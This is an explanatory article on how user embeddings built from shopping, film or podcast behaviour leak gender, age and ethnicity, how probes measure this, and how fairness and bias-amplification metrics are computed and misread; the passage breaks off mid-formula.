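# Bias and fairness in predicting demographic traits from user embeddings

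## What user embeddings are and how they are used to predict demographics

A user embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents one person in a computer model. Shops, social networks and streaming services compute these vectors from what people click, buy, watch or write, and people who behave alike get similar vectors. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong et al., 2026) describes two main uses: comparing the vectors directly to find similar users, and feeding them into other models, such as the one that picks recommendations. The vectors can also be used to predict traits that people never stated, including gender, age and ethnicity. These predictions can be wrong more often for one group of people than for another. Research on fairness in demographic prediction measures that difference and looks for ways to reduce it.

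User modelling is much older than embeddings. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) traces it to the late 1970s, when Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program that recommended novels like a librarian, based on the stereotype it assigned to each reader. Early systems mostly asked people about themselves. *Fairness Analysis of Graph Neural Networks for Behavioral User Modeling* (Purificato, 2025) calls this explicit profiling and contrasts it with implicit profiling, which infers the same information from behaviour. Modern systems rely on inference because people find forms tedious and guard their privacy.

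### From a log to a vector

Ana is an invented customer of an online shop that logs what she does. Her log is probably much like the one that Klenitskiy, Fatkulin and colleagues (2025), in *Encode Me If You Can*, used in a user-modelling competition. The competition log records five kinds of event: purchases, cart additions, cart removals, page visits and searches. Every event has a customer number and a time, and product events also have an item number, a category and a price band. Most customers leave little data. About 18.4 million people visited an average of about eight pages each, and fewer than 750,000 bought anything. Ana is one of the more active customers. She searched for running shoes, put two pairs in her cart, removed one, bought the other, and later ordered a drill and two novels. Nothing in her log states her gender or age.

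Matrix factorisation is the oldest of the common ways to turn such a log into a vector. The shop makes a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product, and marks what each customer chose. It then looks for a short vector for each customer and each product, so that multiplying a customer's vector by a product's roughly reproduces their entry in the table. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) applied this method to Facebook Likes. The table had rows for 58,466 American volunteers and columns for 55,814 Likes, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, shrank each row to 100 numbers. The table can also give some actions more weight than others, as in one model by Klenitskiy and colleagues that counted a purchase three times as heavily as an addition to the cart.

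The table loses the order of events, which an autoencoder keeps. An encoder reads Ana's events in order and compresses them into a single vector, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the whole sequence from that vector alone. Training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt sequence as close to the original as possible, so the vector has to hold whatever matters most for the reconstruction. Klenitskiy and colleagues' best single model was an autoencoder. They tested it on three validation tasks, none of which concerned demographics: predicting who would stop using the shop, which categories people would buy from and which products they would buy. Its scores summed to 2.40, against 2.20 for the better of their two main factorisation models.

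Graph neural networks add information from other people. Users become the nodes of a network, and an edge joins two of them if they are connected in some way. Where there are no friendships to use, behaviour can supply the edges: Chen, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *CatGCN*, joined any two Alibaba shoppers who had clicked on the same product, which gave 14.6 million edges among some 167,000 people. Each user starts with a vector of their own features, and the network then updates it by message passing:

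$$h_u^{(k)} = \text{UPDATE}\left(h_u^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_v^{(k-1)} : v \in N(u)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_u^{(k)}$ is the vector of user $u$ after round $k$, and $N(u)$ is the set of that user's neighbours. Suppose the first number in Ana's vector is 0.2, and the first numbers in her two neighbours' vectors are 0.8 and 0.6. If the network aggregates by averaging, the message is 0.7. If it then updates by averaging the message with Ana's current number, her number becomes 0.45. Real networks learn the weights used in these steps. After two rounds, Ana's vector also contains information from her neighbours' neighbours.

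Text encoders and language models can also produce user vectors. Klenitskiy and colleagues wrote out each customer's last 64 events as plain text, one per line, ran the text through a small language model and used the model's internal numbers as the customer's vector. This ranked second among their single approaches. Text that users write themselves can also be used. *POLAR* (2026) describes vectors learned from text, interactions or both as standard tools, which early work already used to predict demographics. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026), which concerns the Chinese payment platform Alipay, covers datasets of 100 million to 2 billion users, with about 2,200 tokens (word fragments) of behaviour text per user.

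### From a vector to a predicted trait

No number in Ana's vector is labelled "gender", so the shop needs a second step to predict it. It trains a classifier on the vectors of customers whose gender it already knows, then applies the classifier to everyone else.

The classifier can be as simple as logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Suppose Ana's vector has only three numbers, (0.8, −0.3, 1.1), the weights for "woman" are (1.0, 0.5, 0.9), and the constant is −0.2. The total is 1.44, which corresponds to a probability of 0.81. If the cut-off is 0.5, the shop classifies Ana as a woman.

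Kosinski and colleagues did this with their 100 numbers per person. For traits with two classes, they measured success by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random member of one class than to a random member of the other. The AUC was 0.93 for distinguishing women from men and 0.95 for distinguishing African Americans from Caucasian Americans. The paper describes these figures as the share of cases "correctly classified", which is easy to misread because ranking two people is usually easier than classifying one person alone. For age, predicted and actual values had a correlation of 0.75. A single random Like made the predictions somewhat better than chance, and each further Like helped slightly less than the one before.

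In that study, the vectors existed before anyone looked at the gender labels. Other systems combine the two steps. In *Relation-aware Heterogeneous Graph for User Profiling*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a graph network and its final classifier together, so the labels shaped the vectors. This difference matters for determining what an embedding contains. A probe is a simple classifier trained on finished embeddings to test whether a trait can be read from them, and its success shows that the information was already there.

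Some traits can now be predicted without labelled users. Kozaczuk and colleagues split shoppers' vectors into components, had a language model name each component from example users, and then searched the named components with ordinary phrases. For two life events, becoming a parent and moving home, the top of the resulting ranking contained 5.3 times as many matching users as a random sample of the same size would. They warn that this method makes sensitive traits easier to infer.

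### Who makes the predictions, and why

*What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* gives two long-standing reasons for inferring demographics: marketers want to reach a chosen audience, and forensic investigators want to know whether someone online is who they appear to be. Demographic predictions can affect advertising even when they are implicit. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (2023) noted that, of the three traits it considered (gender, political orientation and sexual orientation), Facebook still offered only gender as an explicit targeting option. A model that optimises who sees an advertisement can still learn the other two implicitly.

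Platforms often already have user embeddings that they built for other purposes. *Learning Universal User Representations Leveraging Cross-domain User Intent at Snapchat* (Ju, Collins et al., 2025) describes an effort to learn general-purpose embeddings from behaviour across different parts of the app. A company with such embeddings needs little more than labels and a small classifier to predict another trait. Some platforms estimate age this way to decide which users should get restrictions meant for minors.

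Social media posts usually come to academic researchers without demographic data, and the people who post are not a representative sample of the population. Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017), in *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?*, reviewed 91 studies and argued that predicted traits let researchers reweight such samples and study health differences between groups. Auditors checking whether a service treats women and men alike also need to know which users are women, and they may have to rely on predictions if the service never asked.

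In much of the technical literature, though, researchers predict gender and age only because these are convenient labels for testing a new kind of user model. *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (2026) is about predicting film ratings. Its method learns from both the ratings and which films people chose to rate, and one argument for the resulting embeddings is that they predicted the gender and age of 943 MovieLens users better than embeddings from ratings alone. *Instruction-aware User Embedding via Synergistic Language and Representation Modeling* (2025) tests its embeddings on domains that include "basic attributes". By this standard, an embedding is better if it reveals more about a person. The differences between models can also be small. When Chen and colleagues sorted Tencent users into seven age classes, their model was right 25.1% of the time and the runner-up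 24.7%.

### Counting the errors

Overall accuracy doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. A confusion matrix separates them by comparing each person's true class with the predicted one. In the following invented example, the model must identify the women among 1,000 users.

| | Model predicts woman | Model predicts man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 240 (true positives) | 60 (false negatives) | 300 |
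| **Men** | 70 (false positives) | 630 (true negatives) | 700 |

The base rate is the share of users who are women, 300 of 1,000 or 30%. Recall is the share of women whom the model correctly classifies as women, 240 of 300 or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of men whom it wrongly classifies as women, 70 of 700 or 10%. Precision is the share of users classified as women who are women, 240 of 310 or 77%. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, 870 of 1,000 or 87%.

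Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 100 of the 1,000 users are women, and recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 10%, the model finds 80 women and wrongly labels 90 men as women, so precision drops to 47%. An advertiser who buys the list would get more men than women, even though the model's error rates for each group have not changed.

Accuracy misleads in a different way when one class is much larger. On Alibaba data, Yan and colleagues found that a plain graph network predicted gender with 78.8% accuracy, while a version that distinguishes types of relation reached 78.0%. On macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages the classes equally, the plain network scored 45.5 and the other version 70.0. A model that assigned every user to the majority gender, and was right 78.8% of the time, would have a macro-F1 of about 44, so the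 plain network had learned little more than which gender was in the majority. Cesare and colleagues warn about this problem, but accuracy was the measure most often reported in the studies they reviewed.

### The trait predicted and the groups compared

Assessing whether a model's errors are fair requires choosing groups to compare. The audit attribute defines these groups, and it may or may not be the same characteristic as the target trait, which the model predicts.

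If the model predicts gender, an auditor can compare its errors by age. If 200 of the 300 women in the table are under 50 and the model correctly identifies 170 of them, recall for that group is 85%. If it correctly identifies 70 of the 100 women who are 50 or older, their recall is 70%. Each age group contains women and men, so the auditor can draw up a full confusion matrix for each and compare any rate. The usual fairness criteria assume this situation. Purificato, for instance, writes them with separate symbols for the outcome and the sensitive attribute.

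Now suppose the auditor compares errors between women and men instead. Gender is then both the target trait and the audit attribute, so each group fills only one row of the table. There are no false positives among women, because every woman belongs to the positive class, and there are no false negatives among men. The auditor can only compare the model's accuracy for each group, which is 80% for women and 90% for men. That gap is still meaningful, and it may matter most to people whom a service constantly takes for the wrong gender. But a fairness criterion written for two separate characteristics can't be applied here unchanged.

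### Where the labels come from

All of these rates are calculated as if the labels were true, but the labels are often what people stated about themselves. Kosinski and colleagues took gender and age from Facebook profiles, and *GraphProfiler* (2026) uses a dataset with age and sex from the short tags that Reddit users attach to their names. People joke, lie and leave fields blank. Chen and colleagues had to filter out Tencent users with implausible ages, and *GraphProfiler* was left with 208 Reddit users after checks that included whether a user's label stayed stable. The classifier is also meant for people who don't state their gender or age, and they may not behave like those who do.

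Administrative records are another source. A voter register can give a person's own entry, but several studies in the review by Cesare and colleagues relied on official statistics about names, such as how popular a first name was in a given year or the racial breakdown of people with a given surname. These statistics work for a name like Kayla but less well for Andrea, since a person with that name is probably a woman in the United States and a man in Italy.

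Demographic labels can also come from an observer's guess. Kosinski and colleagues assigned ethnicity to 7,000 users by looking at their profile pictures, so their figure of 0.95 measures agreement with whoever looked at the pictures. In another study that Cesare and colleagues describe, at least two of three paid coders agreed on a person's race for 95.5% of 1,000 photos. This agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, since three people can make the same mistake, and nobody compared the answers with what the people in the photos would have said. If observers misjudge one group more often than another, a model that copies their guesses will look accurate for both groups.

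Some users don't fit any of the labels a model can predict. Yan and colleagues, like most of this literature, treat gender as binary, so a non-binary user is assigned to one of two classes. The confusion matrix doesn't count this as an error because it has no row for non-binary users. Coarse race labels can also leave people out of the evaluation. In the Facebook study, 13% of the users with an ethnicity label were "others", and the main result excludes them because it compares only African Americans with Caucasian Americans.

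## How a user embedding comes to encode gender, age and ethnicity

Ana's shop can compute her vector without knowing any customer's gender, and a probe may still be able to predict her gender from it. Researchers call it leakage when people can recover a demographic trait from an embedding that was not meant to reveal it. Leakage happens because much of what people click, buy and watch is a proxy, a feature correlated with the trait. A single purchase is weak evidence of gender, but an embedding combines the evidence from hundreds of purchases.

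People can easily overlook the gender information in a user embedding because they can't see it in a list of numbers. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, note that people often think of embeddings as private for this reason, and that companies frequently share user embeddings with outside service providers.

### Many weak proxies

Suppose half of a shop's customers are women and half are men, and 55% of the women and 45% of the men click on a certain item. The best way to predict gender from this item is to guess that everyone who clicked is a woman and everyone else is a man. This is right 55% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

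Now suppose there are 100 items like this, and that within each gender a click on one item is independent of clicks on the others. Women click on 55 of them on average and men on 45, with a standard deviation of about 5 in both groups. If the shop calls everyone with more than 50 clicks a woman, it is right about 84% of the time, because the cut-off lies one standard deviation from each group's average. With $n$ items, the accuracy is roughly

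$$\Phi\left(0.1\sqrt{n}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. This gives about 62% for 10 items and 98% for 400. More items help because the gap between the two averages grows in proportion to $n$, while the spread within each group grows only with $\sqrt{n}$.

Real clicks are correlated, though. People who buy running shoes are also more likely to buy running socks, so the socks add little new information. If every pair of items had a correlation of just 0.05 within each gender, the 100 items would identify gender only about 66% of the time, and adding more items of the same kind would never raise this above about 67%. A shop therefore learns more from varied behaviour than from a long record of similar purchases.

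Kosinski and colleagues' Facebook predictions also relied on weak proxies. Fewer than 5% of the users they labelled as gay had Liked an explicitly gay group, so the model had to use popular Likes that were only moderately informative, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". It still reached an AUC of 0.88 for distinguishing gay from heterosexual men, and 0.75 for women. Users may therefore gain little privacy by avoiding obvious giveaways, or from a company deleting the most revealing items from its data.

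### What compression keeps

To count clicks in this way, the shop has to know which items women prefer. A compression method doesn't know this, but it can find the same pattern from the variation between customers. Let $p$ be the share of customers who are women, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the average woman's row of clicks and the average man's. The covariance matrix of the clicks, which records how much each item varies and how items vary together, then splits into two parts:

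$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \Sigma_{\text{within}} + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^{\top}$$

The first part is the average covariance within the two groups, weighted by group size. The second part comes from the difference between the groups' averages. The identity holds because Ana's difference from the average customer is her difference from the average woman plus the average woman's difference from the average customer. These two differences are uncorrelated across customers, so their covariances add.

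In the example with 100 items, each item has a variance of 0.25, and gender accounts for only $0.25 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0025$ of it, or 1%. But gender accounts for about half of the variance along the direction that weights all 100 items equally. The group averages differ by 0.1 on every item, so they are $\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 = 1$ apart in this direction. Gender therefore contributes 0.25 to the variance, and differences within the groups contribute 0.2475, for a total of about 0.50. Every direction at right angles to this one has a variance of only 0.2475.

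Principal component analysis (PCA), a close relative of the singular value decomposition that Kosinski and colleagues used, compresses data by keeping the directions with the most variance. With enough customers, it would keep the gender direction first, even without gender labels.

Real data contain other large differences between people, such as how active they are or whether they have children. If these take up all the directions that PCA keeps, PCA may drop gender. In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) prove that the order in which PCA ranks directions has no general connection to how much each one reveals about a withheld trait. When many features each carry a little information about the trait, much of that information can lie in directions that PCA discards.

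The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when each group makes up half of the users but 0.0475 when one group makes up 5%, so the same difference in average behaviour adds only about a fifth as much variance. Compression is thus more likely to lose information about a small ethnic minority than about gender. African Americans made up 14% of the users whose ethnicity Kosinski and colleagues labelled, yet 100 components were enough to distinguish them well from Caucasian Americans, so the two groups' Likes must have differed considerably on average. Apart from this study, there is much less evidence on ethnicity than on gender and age, partly because MovieLens, the film-rating data used in many of these studies, has no ethnicity labels.

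Longer vectors leave more room for information that a model doesn't need. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial data in which one variable matters for the task and another doesn't. When the model had to compress its input into a very small vector, a probe predicted the irrelevant variable no better than chance. More of the irrelevant information could be recovered from longer vectors.

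### What recommenders learn about their users

A recommender's vectors can also come to encode demographic information because they are trained to predict what people will choose. If women and men tend to watch different films, a vector that reflects gender will predict their choices better. Graph networks can strengthen this effect because they mix in information from neighbours who often belong to the same group.

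Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, tried to prove that leakage is unavoidable. Let $v$ be a user's actual choice, $\hat{v}$ the recommender's prediction and $d$ a trait such as gender. They showed that

$$I(v;\hat{v}) > H(v \mid d) \;\Rightarrow\; I(\hat{v};d) > 0$$

Here $I$ is the information that two variables share, and $H(v \mid d)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the choice once the trait is known. Predictions good enough to pass this threshold must contain information about the trait. The user vectors must contain at least as much, since the recommender computes its predictions from them.

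Resheff and colleagues conclude that any meaningful recommender leaks demographic information, but their theorem sets too high a threshold for accuracy to support this. Suppose 68% of women and 32% of men like a film, and there are equally many of each. Knowing someone's gender then removes about 0.1 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether they like it. The theorem applies only if the recommender's predictions supply more than the remaining 0.9 bits, which requires them to be right nearly 99% of the time. Hardly any recommender is that accurate, so the evidence for leakage has to come from experiments.

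One experiment used MovieLens 1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. Researchers trained a standard recommender on the ratings alone, then trained classifiers to predict gender and age from the finished user vectors. Always guessing "man" would be right 71.7% of the time, while the classifier reached 77.0% with vectors of 10 numbers and 77.8% with vectors of 50. For age, where the largest of seven brackets contained 34.7% of users, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 44.9% as the vectors got longer. The vectors therefore contained demographic information, but the gender predictions were still wrong for more than one user in five.

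Someone who can see only Ana's recommendations may be able to infer her gender and age about as well as someone who has her vector. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) tested how well these traits can be predicted from the lists a recommender shows its users. On the same MovieLens data, its best accuracy was 76.4% for gender and 46.5% for age bracket.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, found that demographic information built up in user embeddings during training. They looked for the combinations of numbers in MovieLens users' embeddings that correlated most strongly with combinations of gender, age and occupation. For the leading combinations, the correlation was about three times as high as when they randomly reassigned the demographic records to users. It was also about 1.5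 times as high after 300 rounds of training as after 5. The model was trained only on people's film preferences, so it must have learned the demographic pattern while learning to predict those preferences.

### Removing gender from the inputs

The MovieLens recommenders never received gender as an input, but some commercial ones do, and deleting that input is an obvious way to try to stop leakage. In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation Algorithms*, Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this on a podcast recommender at Spotify. They trained the model once with gender as an input and once without, then collected the vectors of 9,500 women and 9,500 men. A linear probe identified gender with 99.3% accuracy when the model had the input and about 82% when it didn't. Guessing would give 50% on this balanced sample, so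 listening habits alone still revealed most people's gender.

Beattie and colleagues also predicted users' gender from the podcasts' own vectors. They averaged the vectors of each user's top three podcasts and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier was 83.2% accurate when the recommender had used gender and 82.9% accurate when it hadn't. A team that used these podcast vectors in another product could therefore introduce gender information without handling any user embeddings.

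Removing gender from the recommender's inputs barely changed the classifier's overall accuracy, but it shifted errors from women to men. The share of women mistaken for men fell from 17.9% to 11.3%, while the share of men mistaken for women rose from 15.7% to 23.7%.

Beattie and colleagues also looked for gender in the first principal component, the main direction of variation, as the covariance argument suggests. It pointed almost the same way as the difference between the average man's and the average woman's vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 with gender as an input and 0.91 without. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) But the analysis covered only the 400 users whose vectors were most typical of their gender. Selecting users from the two ends of a direction increases the variation along it, so this result doesn't show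 that gender was the main difference among all 19,000 users.

### Measuring the association between items and gender

A podcast has no gender, but its vector can be closer to those of women or men. Beattie and colleagues adapted several measures of this from research on gender bias in word embeddings. The basic one, entity attribute association (EAA), compares an item $e$ with a set of women $F$ and a set of men $M$:

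$$\text{EAA}(e) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\cos(e,f) \;-\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\cos(e,m)$$

If a podcast has an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with women and 0.30 with men, its EAA is −0.20, meaning it lies closer to men. The group measure, GEAA, is the sum of the EAA scores of all podcasts in a genre. The differential measure, DEAA, is one genre's GEAA minus another's.

The researchers compared true crime, which has more female listeners, with sports, which has more male ones. DEAA was 612 when the recommender used gender and 481 when it didn't, a drop of about a fifth. The effect size, which divides the difference between the genres' average scores by the spread of scores across podcasts, fell only from 1.81 to 1.78. Deleting gender thus weakened the associations overall but left the two genres almost as far apart relative to that spread.

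Totals like these can mislead, because a genre with more podcasts gets a larger total. With gender as an input, GEAA was −521 for sports and 91 for true crime, which Beattie and colleagues took as a sign that sports podcasts were much more strongly gendered. Their R-RIPA measure avoids this problem by averaging the cosine similarity between each podcast and a chosen gender direction. With the difference between the average woman and the average man as that direction, R-RIPA was −0.234 for sports and 0.138 for true crime. Sports podcasts were still more gendered than true crime podcasts, but by a factor of 1.7 rather than nearly 6.

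R-RIPA has its own weakness, since its result depends on how the direction is computed. After the researchers removed gender from the recommender, the association between true crime and women fell slightly, from 0.138 to 0.129, when they used the difference between averages, but rose from 0.132 to 0.182 when they used the direction that a linear classifier had learned. Two auditors who each tried only one of these directions could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

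### Embeddings built for other purposes

Capturing tastes that differ by gender helps a recommender, but embeddings can also encode gender in models built for other purposes. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) examined 11 models that recognise individuals by their eye movements, voice, typing or gait. The models learn only to tell one person from another, yet probes predicted gender with up to 94.8% accuracy from voice, 77.8% from eye movements, 70.4% from gait and 69.1% from typing.

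Leakage also varied a lot with the developer's choice of model, even for the same kind of data. In a gait dataset of 53 people, one model's vectors gave 70.4% accuracy, while two others were close to 50%. For eye movements, a model trained to place recordings of the same person close together leaked more on all three datasets than one trained to sort recordings among a fixed set of people. Khan and colleagues suggest that the training goal explains this, but the two models also had different architectures, which could also explain the difference.

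Bingham and colleagues studied the simplest case, a model that only organises its data. They used a self-organising map, a grid of points that each hold a set of typical answers to a survey. During training, the method takes one respondent at a time, finds the point with the most similar answers, and shifts the answers held by that point and its neighbours slightly towards the respondent's. Each respondent then gets three numbers: the two grid coordinates of their nearest point and the distance between their answers and that point's.

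The researchers trained one map per country on 22 questions about ethics and morals from the World Values Survey, withholding everyone's age. Across the five countries, the rank correlation between age and the distance to the nearest point ranged from 0.52 in the United States to 0.85 in Canada. No single question had a correlation with age stronger than 0.35. PCA, autoencoders and three other common methods reached at most 0.44, even with the best linear combination of all their numbers.

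The same thing happened with US census records, even after the researchers had deleted every column whose correlation with the withheld trait was above 0.3. The map's distance still had a rank correlation of 0.83 with age and 0.69 with income, so deleting the strongest proxies wasn't enough. It isn't fully clear why the self-organising map did so much better than the other methods. Bingham and colleagues prove that neighbouring points on the grid should have similar ages, but their proof doesn't cover the distance to a point, which is what correlated with age.

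They also distinguish information that a classifier can recover somehow from information that lies along a single direction, which they call structured leakage. If a trait has a correlation of $r$ with position along a direction, the two groups' averages in that direction are $|r|/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ standard deviations apart, where $p$ is one group's share of the users. For two groups of equal size and a correlation of 0.8, the gap is 1.6 standard deviations. A shop that segmented its customers along such a direction would largely separate the groups, even if nobody there had thought about gender or trained a probe.

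### How to read a probe result

A probe's accuracy means little unless the reader knows what share of users belong to the largest group. The last column below shows how many of the errors from always guessing that group each probe eliminated.

| Embedding | Trait | Largest group | Probe accuracy | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (Resheff and colleagues) | Gender | 71.7% | 77.8% | 22% |
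| Films (Resheff and colleagues) | Age, seven brackets | 34.7% | 44.9% | 16% |
| Podcasts, gender not an input (Beattie and colleagues) | Gender | 50% | about 82% | about 64% |
| Podcasts, gender an input (Beattie and colleagues) | Gender | 50% | 99.3% | 99% |

The podcast probe eliminated about three times as large a share of the errors as the film probe, although their accuracies were similar (82% and 77.8%). Ignoring the size of the largest group can also make leakage appear where there may be none. Khan and colleagues compared all their gender results with 50%. In one eye-movement dataset, however, 57.3% of the people were men, so one model's probe accuracy of 56.9% is no evidence of leakage.

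A powerful probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. In 2019 work on language models, summarised in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Hewitt and Liang proposed also giving the probe a control task with random labels. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task, which they call selectivity, indicates how much of its success comes from the embedding. Another control is to run the probe on vectors from an untrained model. In *Bayes-Sufficient Representations*, even a model with random weights produced vectors that contained information from the input. If a probe predicts gender equally well from trained and untrained vectors, the gender information it uses didn't come from training.

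*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about how powerful a probe should be. Some prefer simple linear probes because their success is easier to credit to the embedding. Others want the most flexible probe available because a weak one underestimates what the embedding encodes. A linear probe looks for a weighted sum that separates the groups. If women and men have the same average vector but women's vectors are more spread out, a linear probe will do poorly, while a nonlinear one can use the difference in spread. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore treats a failed linear probe as weak evidence that a trait is absent.

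The right probe depends on the question. A linear probe shows what an ordinary business model could easily pick up. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* describes linear classifiers on frozen user embeddings as a common way to evaluate them for advertising, marketing and risk control. To find out whether a determined outsider could recover gender, an auditor should try several nonlinear probes too. Khan and colleagues did this and reported the result from the best of four probe types.

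Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the original model relies on the trait. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a model's internal numbers can hold leftover information that no later step uses. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), whose probes scored highly on properties that a model didn't need for its task. Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested for reliance by removing a property from a language model's vectors and measuring how the model's behaviour changed. They found that a probe's accuracy didn't correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

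The same test would work for Ana. If the shop removed the gender information from her vector and her recommendations stayed the same, the recommender wasn't relying on that information, even if a probe could easily read it. Beattie and colleagues left the analysis of ranked recommendations to later work, so their results show that the podcast vectors encoded gender, but not how much this changed which podcasts listeners were recommended.

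## How models exaggerate group differences

Bias amplification means that a model's predictions show a stronger link between a group and a trait than the data do. For example, if women buy more novels than men, a model that predicts gender often overstates that difference. If 60% of a shop's novel buyers are women and the model labels 80% of the buyers as women, it has amplified the link by 20 percentage points.

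### Measuring amplification

The first measure came from research on photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to recognise both what people in a photo were doing and whether they were women or men. For each activity $o$ and gender $g$, they counted how often the two appeared together, $c(o,g)$, and computed that gender's share of the activity:

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

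Women made up 66% of the people cooking in the training photos, but 84% in the model's predictions for new photos, an amplification of 0.18. The full measure averages this change across activities, using the share of whichever gender was the majority for each activity in the training data. The average was 0.050 overall and larger, at 0.072, for activities in which one gender's share was above 70%.

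This measure can get the direction of a link wrong when one group is larger. A second set of photos had about 2.5 times as many men as women, and men appeared in 56% of the photos with ovens. The measure therefore treats ovens as linked to men, although 56% is well below men's 71% share of all the photos. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found in *Directional Bias Amplification* that the model strengthened the link between ovens and women, and that the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

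They proposed a replacement that compares each group with the base rate and separates two kinds of error. Let $A$ be a person's true group and $T$ their true trait, with hats for predictions:

$$\Delta_{\text{group}\to\text{trait}} = P(\hat{T}=t \mid A=a) - P(T=t \mid A=a)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{trait}\to\text{group}} = P(\hat{A}=a \mid T=t) - P(A=a \mid T=t)$$

For each pair of a group and a trait, the measure adds the change if the two occur together more often than chance would predict and subtracts it if they occur together less often. It then divides the total by the number of pairs.

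Suppose a shop has 1,000 female and 1,000 male customers, and 40% of the women and 30% of the men are parents. A model that predicts parenthood labels 55% of the women and 20% of the men as parents. The predicted rate is 15 points too high for women and 10 points too low for men. Both errors widen the gap between the groups, so group-to-trait amplification is their average size, 0.125. Now suppose the shop uses a model to predict gender instead, and it labels 70% of the parents as women. Women are actually 400 of the 700 parents, or 57%, so trait-to-group amplification is about 0.13.

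The two directions of amplification need different fixes. In the photos that Zhao and colleagues used, men made up 70% of the people shown with keyboards, but 83% in the model's predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model predicted too few keyboards in photos of men, but mistook too many people with keyboards for men. The gender predictor, not the keyboard detector, caused the exaggeration and needed fixing. They also point out that a developer can eliminate trait-to-group amplification by not predicting gender.

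For two groups, group-to-trait amplification also depends on the false positives and false negatives in each group's confusion matrix. The share of a group that a model puts in the positive class equals the true share, plus the false positives, minus the false negatives, all as fractions of the whole group. The gap between two groups therefore grows when the favoured group gets more false positives, the other group gets more false negatives, or both. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) uses this decomposition to study automated scoring of work by English language learners. Amplification doesn't capture errors that cancel out, so a model with as many false positives as false negatives in every group has no amplification, however inaccurate it is.

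Later measures address other problems. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, consider photos of cooking in which half the people are women, but most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men don't. A model may learn to associate hairnets with women and exaggerate a link that the balanced labels conceal. Their measure asks how well a separate classifier can predict the trait from the group, once using the true traits ($\Psi^D$) and once using the model's predictions ($\Psi^M$):

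$$\text{DPA} = \frac{\Psi^M - \Psi^D}{\Psi^M + \Psi^D}$$

A rise in predictability from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a score of about 0.03, while a rise from 0 to 0.05 gives 1, the maximum. This reflects the idea that introducing a bias is worse than adding to an existing one. But a rise from 0 to 0.001 would also score 1, so the raw values should be reported alongside the score.

Comparing predictions with the training data can also mislead if the new users differ from the training users. If 30% of last year's customers were women but only 20% of this year's are, a model that predicts every customer's gender correctly will seem to have exaggerated the male majority. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) avoids this by comparing predictions with the test set's true labels. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) extends directional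 measurement to image captions.

Most of these figures come from photos, and even there they are unstable. Wang and Russakovsky found that amplification often changed a lot when they retrained the same model from a different random starting point, while the model's accuracy barely changed. Of 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 reported a fairness result without error bars.

### Hard decisions

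The simplest cause of exaggeration is turning probabilities into labels. Suppose Ana's shop has 2,000 customers in two clusters of 1,000. Men make up 70% of one cluster and 60% of the other, and the shop knows nothing else about anyone. Its most accurate choice is to label every customer a man, which is right 65% of the time. It then counts no women, although 35% of its customers are women. If the shop keeps the probabilities instead, it gives each customer in the first cluster a 0.3 chance of being a woman and each customer in the second a 0.4 chance. These average 0.35, which matches the true share of women.

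Here the rule labels everyone in both clusters a man, which exaggerates the majority but erases the difference between the clusters. If the clusters were 60% and 40% men, the same rule would label everyone in the first a man and everyone in the second a woman. The gap would grow from 20 points to 100, and the directional measure would be 0.40. In the original example the measure is −0.05, which indicates a slight reduction in bias, even though the rule labels no one in the shop a woman. An auditor should therefore also compare the overall share of predicted women with the true share.

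Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, proved that this happens even to the best possible classifier. They assumed that the features follow a normal distribution in each class, with equal variances in both classes and no correlation within a class. Let $p$ be the larger class's share and $D$ the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. The most accurate classifier over-predicts the larger class by

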